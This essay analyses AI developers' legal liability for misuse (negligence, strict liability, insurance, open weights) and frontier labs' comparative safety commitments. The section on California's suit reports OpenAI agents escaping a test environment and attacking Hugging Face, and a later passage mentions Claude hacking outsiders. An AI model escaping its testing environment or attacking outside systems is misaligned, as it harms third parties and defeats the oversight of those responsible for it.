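Where no specific AI law applies, victims may still be able to sue. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongful harm) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Deployers can also be liable for negligence.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If the precaution would reduce the probability of a loss *L* by *P*, leaving it out is unreasonable when

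*B* < *P* × *L*

A hypothetical filter costs $50 million a year and reduces the annual chance of an attack that would cause $1 trillion in harm by one in 10,000. It prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, so a reasonable developer would install it. If it reduces the chance by only one in 100,000, it prevents $10 million a year and isn't worth its cost under this test. The outcome could therefore depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

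A company can't avoid liability just by showing that its competitors take the same risks. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which the court found a tugboat owner at fault because its tugs had no working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them at the time, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards such as NIST's can also influence what a court considers reasonable. A developer that ignores such a standard may therefore have to explain why, even though no law required it to comply.

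### When a criminal comes between the company and the harm

Courts used to be quicker to hold that a deliberate crime broke the link between an earlier careless act and the harm. Under the modern American rule, the crime doesn't automatically relieve the careless party of liability if the danger of such a crime is what made the act careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a building's entrance unlocked despite repeated assaults there may be liable for the next one.

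Two lawsuits over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center show how differently courts may treat the maker of a product and the party closer to the attack. Terrorists killed six people with a truck bomb in the garage under the towers. The Port Authority, which owned the site, sued companies that had made the fertiliser and other ingredients. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the bombing. In the other lawsuit, the Port Authority was the defendant. Its security staff had warned in 1985 that the garage could be bombed, and in 2005 a jury found it 68% at fault and the terrorists 32%. New York's highest court overturned that result in 2011 because the Port Authority had government immunity, a defence that a private company would not normally have.

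A frontier developer is somewhat like the fertiliser maker, since it sells a general-purpose product to people it doesn't know. But it also resembles the Port Authority, because it has often warned about the kind of attack that victims might sue over. Anthropic has written that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user. If someone used such a model in an attack, its developer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

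New York's original version of the RAISE Act would have dealt with this problem by making a developer responsible for an attacker's harm only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor, the attack was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These sensible conditions would protect a developer whose good safeguards fail against an ingenious attacker, but not one that released a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards.

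To win a case, victims must show both that the harm was foreseeable and that better precautions would probably have prevented it. The developer may reply that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere. In California, Ramakrishnan notes, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer escape liability by arguing that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that a human criminal was the real cause.

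Courts are beginning to hear cases about violence by people who used chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes one in which a woman says OpenAI knew that the man stalking her was dangerous. A warning about a specific user makes a crime much easier to foresee than a general fear that someone may misuse a model. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable.

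These cases involve far smaller harms than a catastrophe, but they may settle legal questions that would matter after one, such as when a developer must act on signs that a user is dangerous. The same question could arise for a deployer that sees those signs first.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularised the principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", which Narayanan and Kapoor call the "least cost avoider". If the law makes the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for that harm, the party has a reason to prevent it, because paying would cost more.

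Suppose a developer supplies a model to 200 deployers. A filter against dangerous requests would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. The developer could build one for everyone for $4 million, whereas each deployer would have to spend $100,000, or $20 million in total. Checking customers' identities would prevent another $3 million of harm. Deployers already know their customers, so the checks would cost them $5,000 each, or $1 million in total. The developer doesn't know them and would have to spend $6 million.

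| Who must pay for the harm | Precautions worth taking | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Filter | $4 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| Deployers alone, in equal shares | Identity checks | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Developer for harm a filter would prevent, deployers for harm identity checks would prevent | Both | $5 million | $13 million | $8 million |

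The best result comes from assigning each precaution to the party that can take it most cheaply. That depends partly on how many companies deploy the model, because with fewer than 40, even the filter would be cheaper for them to build separately.

If a court can't divide liability this neatly, it may be better to place all of it on the developer. The developer could require identity checks in its contracts and pay each deployer $5,000 to carry them out, which would produce the same $8 million benefit. The deployers could in theory split the cost of the filter, at $20,000 each, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

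### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wants negligence to be the main basis of developers' liability, partly because it covers many kinds of conduct. A developer can be negligent in how it protects a model from theft, uses it internally, releases its weights, or entrusts a dangerous but properly working version to a particular customer. In several of these cases there is no deployer to sue, and product liability might not apply because the developer may not have sold anything.

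Other scholars favour strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. The law already applies it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Victims would not have to prove what a secretive company did wrong. Developers would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to hold back a model that is too dangerous to release even with care.

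Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could lead developers to withhold models that do more good than harm. A developer receives only part of the benefit when a hospital uses its model to repair a security flaw, but under strict liability it might have to pay for all the harm when a criminal uses the same ability. In a negligence case, a court can consider the benefits to other people. The objection is persuasive for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills, but much weaker for detailed help with growing a pandemic virus, which few legitimate users need.

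Negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If an attacker used a model to shut down a country's payment systems, many businesses could lose a great deal of money and have no claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty not to release AI agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This duty would seem to cover an agent that broke into a bank on a criminal's orders.

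Victims may also find it hard to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by behaving in a way that closely resembles a serious crime. That would help victims if a model readily gave a stranger instructions for a weapon. The inference would be less convincing if the attacker had spent months finding a jailbreak, since even a careful developer's safeguards can fail.

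Europe is about to rely more heavily on strict product liability. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025. But its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product won't have to prove carelessness, and the maker can't reduce its liability merely because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Courts will still have to decide whether a model is defective because a criminal could use it.

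### Damages that no company could pay

A company can't lose more than it has, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit over a catastrophe. If a developer with $100 billion in assets releases a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that causes $2 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's expected loss from lawsuits is at most $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what preventing the attack would be worth. For a deployer with $10 million in assets, the expected loss is at most $10,000, which is a strong reason not to rely on lawsuits against small deployers.

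Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would have its own money at risk and could demand better safeguards. But in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Congress dealt with a similar problem in the American nuclear industry by capping liability at the amount of insurance available. Kierans and colleagues observe that this helps victims receive money quickly but does not limit the harm an accident can do.

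They also point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate, and conclude that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their systems. The comparison is useful but doesn't settle which AI company should be responsible. A nuclear operator runs the plant, usually with a reactor that another company designed. A developer that serves its own model is in much the same position, but when a deployer runs an open-weight model, the deployer looks more like the operator.

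### Open release

Liability poses a particular problem for developers of open-weight models, who lose control of a model once they release it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that open release may add significant danger, but also says that it lets outside researchers study the model's inner workings and makes power less concentrated in a few large companies. Strict liability could end open releases by developers with enough assets to be worth suing, while doing little to deter those that are abroad or have few assets.

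Under negligence law, a court could ask whether releasing a particular model was reasonable. The benefits could easily justify releasing a model that adds little to what attackers already have. A developer would find it much harder to defend publishing the weights of a model that could help make a pandemic virus, particularly if the developer knew that anyone could remove the safeguards for a small sum. The EU's AI Act draws a similar distinction. It exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not models that pose systemic risk.

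### Harm that comes too late to compensate

Liability prevents a catastrophe only if fear of it changes how companies behave beforehand. Compensation cannot bring back people who die in an engineered pandemic, and there may be no working courts to award it or solvent companies to pay it. Even after a smaller attack, investigators might never find out which model the attackers used.

Ramakrishnan warns that this fear may also discourage developers from investigating new dangers and telling others about them, because a worrying test result could become evidence that they had foreseen the harm. Society depends on these developers to discover what their models can do.

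Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and that governments urgently need rules that apply before harm occurs, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers investigate their models properly. A legal duty to test would make it harder for a company to protect itself by staying ignorant of its models' risks. Liability would still be useful for precautions that regulators overlooked.

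### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The case may show how readily a court will treat harm from a frontier model as foreseeable, although the attack was not misuse by people.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, yet tested them without their usual safeguards in an environment they could escape. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. Bonta says it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping, and has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The later incidents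 can't prove what OpenAI should have known in July, but its warnings and any earlier escapes could.

OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The tugboat case suggests why this may be a poor defence, although Bonta's suit isn't about negligence. He relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety.

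Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could prevent later harm, which compensation can't. If the court accepts that OpenAI's own warnings made the attack foreseeable, future victims of misuse could use the same reasoning against a developer. They would still have to overcome the argument that a criminal, not the company, was responsible, and this case won't test that argument.

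Another suit that month deals more directly with misuse. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, citing the danger that their models will enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. The groups want a court to act before such an attack happens, so they can't point to a particular attacker or a victim whom better safeguards would have saved. They are not suing the companies that deploy the models, except where a developer also sells its own products.

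## Is being safer than rivals an adequate standard?

A court can find a company negligent even if its whole industry takes the same risk, as the tugboat case showed. Several frontier developers' own policies follow a different principle, that the safeguards they owe the public depend partly on what other developers do. Under these policies, what a developer owes can depend heavily on which other developers it compares itself with.

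### Four standards

An absolute standard requires risk to stay below a fixed limit, whatever rivals do. A marginal-risk standard requires only that a model not add significantly to the danger that existing models and tools pose. A developer could also promise to be safer than its least safe rival, or to match the safest one.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have equally capable models. A's safeguards block 80% of serious misuse attempts, B's block 70% and C's block 30%. A and B adopt the same standard, while C follows none.

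| Standard that A and B adopt | A, now at 80 | B, now at 70 | If C falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit of 90 | Must reach 90 or withhold its model | Must reach 90 or withhold its model | Nothing changes |
| No significant marginal risk | May fall to about 30 | May fall to about 30 | Both may fall to about 10 |
| Better than the weakest rival | May fall to 31 | May fall to 31 | Both may fall to 11 |
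| As good as the best | Must stay at 80 | Must rise to 80 | Nothing changes |

The marginal-risk standard allows such a steep decline because attackers who know which model is weakest already use C's, so they would gain almost nothing if A lowered its score to 30. But if A's model can help with an attack that C's model cannot, C's weak safeguards are irrelevant, and A needs strong ones under this standard too.

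Requiring developers to match the best raises the level of safety, but if A has to match only its rivals, its score can fall to 70 before B catches up. A rule based on the best score any developer has reached so far would prevent this. It would still leave C at 30, and it might require too little of A and B. At a score of 80, one attempt in five succeeds, which would be intolerable if a single success could start a pandemic.

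The baseline for marginal risk also moves with every release. If the rule allows each new model to add up to 5% to the existing danger, ten releases can raise the danger by 63% without any developer breaking the rule.

### What the policies require

OpenAI classifies its models against a fixed baseline. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help towards a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A rival's newer model therefore doesn't lower the risk level OpenAI assigns to its own.

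Rivals matter when OpenAI decides how much protection such a model needs. Another developer might produce an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

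In the example, A could point to C and drop from 80 to 31 without breaking the last condition. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this either, because attackers who can already use C's model would gain little from A's weaker safeguards. The clause stops A and B from becoming less safe than C but allows them to fall almost to C's level.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, also considers rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarise that reasoning.

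Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, addresses competitors in three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, one that could double the speed of AI progress.

Anthropic is in the lead when it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it can. This standard is close to absolute, but it applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

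*Every relevant competitor has strong protections.* Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying its own work if necessary.

When one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic must make a significant effort to adopt something as effective if it could do so at comparable or lower cost, but it need not delay anything. The policy's term for this is "general upleveling".

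The most likely situation may be that several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and a single careless competitor is enough to release it from the duty to match the rest. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, the strictest of these commitments may never have much effect.

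When none of the commitments requires a delay, Anthropic may rely on marginal risk to justify going ahead if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve. In its Risk Report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

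Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. This promise is valuable because a company that reports only marginal risk can make a very dangerous situation look acceptable. But the policy sets no level of risk above which the board and the Trust must refuse.

The table sorts these provisions under the four standards. It also includes three rules from 2025: Google DeepMind's requirement for internal approval before release, Meta's rule about models that uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and xAI's cap on answers to restricted requests.

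| Provision | Closest standard | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's marginal-risk clause** | Better than a weak rival, with a marginal-risk condition | The announcement, and how the two companies' public safeguards compare; hardly anything about overall risk |
| **Anthropic in the lead** | Absolute, while the lead lasts | Very little, because the trigger depends on unreleased models |
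| **Anthropic when all competitors are strong** | As good as the others | Public safeguards, but not security or internal use |
| **Anthropic's general upleveling** | As good as the best, if the cost is comparable | Whether it adopted a visible safeguard, but not what that would have cost |
| **Anthropic's approval rule** | Marginal risk | Whether the published analysis covers the required subjects |
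| **Google DeepMind's release rule** | A limit that the company judges for itself | Little, unless the company publishes the full argument |
| **Meta's stopping rule** | Marginal risk | Much of it, if testers get a version without safeguards |
| **xAI's refusal rate** | A fixed limit on answers, not on risk | Most of it, using a similar set of questions |

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the board voted on a risky model but would not assess whether the decision was sound.

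xAI's promise is the easiest to check and one of the least informative. Anthropic's most demanding promise is among the hardest to check. An outside body with access to several developers' unreleased models could solve much of this problem, because it could compare them without any company having to show its work to a competitor.

### The case for a race to the top

A comparative standard is easier to check than a fixed limit on risk. A government laboratory can put the same requests to two companies' models and report which one blocks more, as CAISI did with sensitive biological questions in July. Nobody can measure the yearly chance that a model will contribute to a pandemic, so a company that claims to be below a fixed limit asks the public to trust a much less certain estimate.

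Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that a company can improve its rivals by competing with them. He made this argument on 21 October 2026 in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes this strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", as Anthropic raising the standard for the whole industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. Amodei says the strategy is far more effective when the company using it is at the frontier, presumably because rivals have little reason to imitate a company that is losing.

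Amodei listed nine decisions that he says made AI safer but hurt Anthropic commercially. One was delaying the release of Mythos-class models, which Anthropic first had in February. He thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Another was its strict filtering of biology. According to Constantin, Amodei said biologists joke about the filters and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He also said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

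Anthropic supported California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the other six:

- an essay by Amodei on AI policy;
- a dispute with the US Department of War;
- support for export controls;
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- extensive published reports on its models;
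- a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, but believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's hand.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. It is weaker evidence of how safe the company is, because the cost of a decision doesn't measure the protection it provides. For example, the biology filters make models harder to misuse even if they cost far less than the stock contribution, which may do a great deal of good but doesn't have that effect.

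For the race to the top to work, rivals must also copy the safeguards. They have certainly copied the written policies. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track. CA23 criticizes Anthropic's strategy overall but concludes that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

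There is less evidence that rivals copy safeguards that annoy customers. If rivals advertise their models as less restrictive in biology, as Amodei says, then competition is partly undermining one of Anthropic's most important protections. Customers who do harmless research have good reason to prefer the model that interrupts them less. A race to the top works best for safeguards that customers like or never notice, but preventing catastrophic misuse often requires safeguards that annoy them.

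Companies can copy exceptions to safety commitments as easily as the commitments themselves. OpenAI added its marginal-risk clause six months after Anthropic adopted a similar exception in October 2024, though OpenAI may have arrived at the idea independently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

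### Calvin's objections

Calvin was responding to Anthropic's defence of its leaked draft of a federal AI bill. He listed nine things he found hard to reconcile with the company's concern for safety. Four were about speed. Anthropic had formed a team to design its own chips and made deals for $500 billion of computing power. Its Claude models led 26% of its AI development tasks, and it was spending heavily on computing power to accelerate its research.

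Two of Calvin's objections concerned Anthropic's policies. The company had dropped its promise to pause, and it was the first to supplement its main framework with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin said set no binding rules for using models inside the company.

The last three were about Anthropic's dealings with the government and the public. Anthropic wrote a letter to Congress saying that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. After the White House accord in September, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it enormously difficult for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

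Mowshowitz reports that Amodei called the first four ordinary business and noted that they predated Anthropic's call to slow the frontier. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them, but he seems to think a company making many decisions should expect some mistakes.

Amodei is right that a few errors don't discredit a strategy, but the three he conceded all leaned in the company's favour. Calvin chose the list, so this doesn't prove a pattern, but it is what one would expect if commercial pressure were influencing Anthropic's judgement. A company that relies on being better than its rivals should be especially careful about such errors, because it also judges how much better it is.

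Buying computing power and speeding up research are ordinary business for a company that wants to lead, and Amodei's strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front. But Anthropic's speed also affects how fast its rivals feel they must move. If the race to the top depends on keeping up in the race for capability, a fair assessment has to subtract that added pressure from whatever good Anthropic's example does. Amodei doesn't account for this pressure in his list of costly decisions.

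### A duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026) that the leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building such machines by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that is moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility also has a greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary.

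The argument is about superintelligence, but it applies equally well to misuse. Suppose a developer releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, on the grounds that rivals will soon release similar ones. The developer can hardly treat its rivals' conduct as fixed if it has the money, expertise and political access to help change it.

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic has also called for a coordinated way to pause. These proposals go beyond Amodei's approach of seeking laws that require transparency first and binding rules later, which Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised. Transformer called that approach a "negligently risky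 bet" given how serious and urgent he said the dangers were, and accused Anthropic of having watered down bills in the past.

The leaked bill suggests that Anthropic was still asking for less than its warnings imply. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, provided an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. He said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to clarify what states could still do. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

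In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the government should be able to block a frontier model first and argue about it afterwards, since some mistakes cannot be undone. Mowshowitz also objects that the developer would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Anthropic has reason to fear hasty intervention after the June order against Fable 5. But for a model that could help start a pandemic, losing a few weeks of sales is far less harmful than a release that nobody can reverse, and a quick appeal could limit the damage from a mistaken order.

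Soares also criticises how Anthropic talks about the danger. In September the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that claim almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety.

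One evasive interview is limited evidence, and a chief executive may sincerely think that disaster is unlikely. But Anthropic's reason for continuing without a promise to pause is that other developers won't stop. If its chief executive plays down the danger, voters and legislators have less reason to force those developers to stop.

A duty to do "everything" has no obvious limit, since a company can always spend more on lobbying or speak more bluntly. A more workable duty would require a developer's political effort to match the seriousness of its own warnings. Anthropic has accepted a small part of this by requiring itself to report its advocacy when it relies on marginal risk. It could strengthen the rule by publishing every bill it circulates to legislators, so the public doesn't have to learn of them from leaks.

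### Ranked first, and still "not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 a broad group of public figures endorsed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also say it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has weakened its pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

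The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) explains that the statement challenges Anthropic's public image ahead of its share offering. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Soares. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) notes that Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. He is a leading figure in a movement that wants faster technological progress. People with such different aims can agree that a company's marketing is misleading without agreeing on how dangerous its models are. The number of signatories is therefore weaker evidence about risk than it might seem.

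The signatories also say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". That is not a fair description of the largest change, since the company openly announced that it was dropping its promise to pause. It is fairer to say this about cyberattacks, which Anthropic removed from the policy without giving a reason.

Max Tegmark, who founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement, and the institute promoted it in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Four months earlier, the institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index had ranked Anthropic first. These positions are consistent because the index compares companies with one another, while the statement judges Anthropic against what its signatories think safety requires.

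*The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the index. Anthropic led in five of six areas, including transparency, safety frameworks and governance. But the experts criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

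Such ratings help identify which companies publish their test results, have a serious safety framework and give someone the authority to enforce it. They are much less useful for judging how many attackers a company stops. A developer could earn a high grade for governance and still release a model with an undiscovered jailbreak. An overall rank can also hide a serious weakness in one area behind good grades in the others. The index came out in early July, so the experts could not consider OpenAI's disclosure later that month that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, or Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its research threshold.

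Ranking first on the index also doesn't mean that a company has met an absolute standard. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the index found the industry as a whole failing to deal with "existential" threats, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The top-rated company's plan for addressing the threat of novel biological weapons also falls short of Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry.

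Mowshowitz holds that Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". If preventing disaster mainly requires a company to care about safety and run its operations well, Anthropic has faults to correct but could succeed. If the problem is much harder than that, Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim for everyone, and choosing the best developer won't be enough. How hard it is to prevent misuse depends partly on whether filters and account checks can keep working as models improve and attackers adapt.

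### "If not us, someone worse"

The best defence of this argument is that the case against pausing alone also applies to leaving the industry for good. If a careful developer left, its less careful rivals would gain its customers and the political influence that comes with them. CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. An absolute standard that only conscientious companies obeyed could therefore drive them out of the industry and leave AI development to less careful ones.

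This is a serious reason for a careful company to keep working, especially where its rivals' models are just as capable and less protected. But it doesn't establish how safe the company's own models must be. In the earlier example, A could make the same argument whether it scored 80 or 31. Like the case against pausing, the argument is weakest for a model that can do something no rival's model can.

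The most forceful reply comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who once accepted the argument. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still believes that the company attracts altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but argues that if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, altruism becomes a reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify if they serve that purpose.

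According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually it came to see advancing it as desirable. At each stage, its staff could reasonably believe they were more careful than their competitors, so comparing themselves with rivals gave them no point at which to stop. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

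Every developer can also cast itself as "us" and the others as "someone worse". Some of them must be wrong, and a company with billions of dollars at stake is poorly placed to discover that it is one of them. Whether a particular developer's presence in the race makes the world better off is a factual question, though an uncertain one. The developer could do more harm than good if its models speed up its rivals more than its example restrains them, or if its safeguards fall behind theirs. Zarkesh left partly after losing confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain the benefits of continuing when it relies on marginal risk, but not to say in advance what evidence would make it lose the same confidence.
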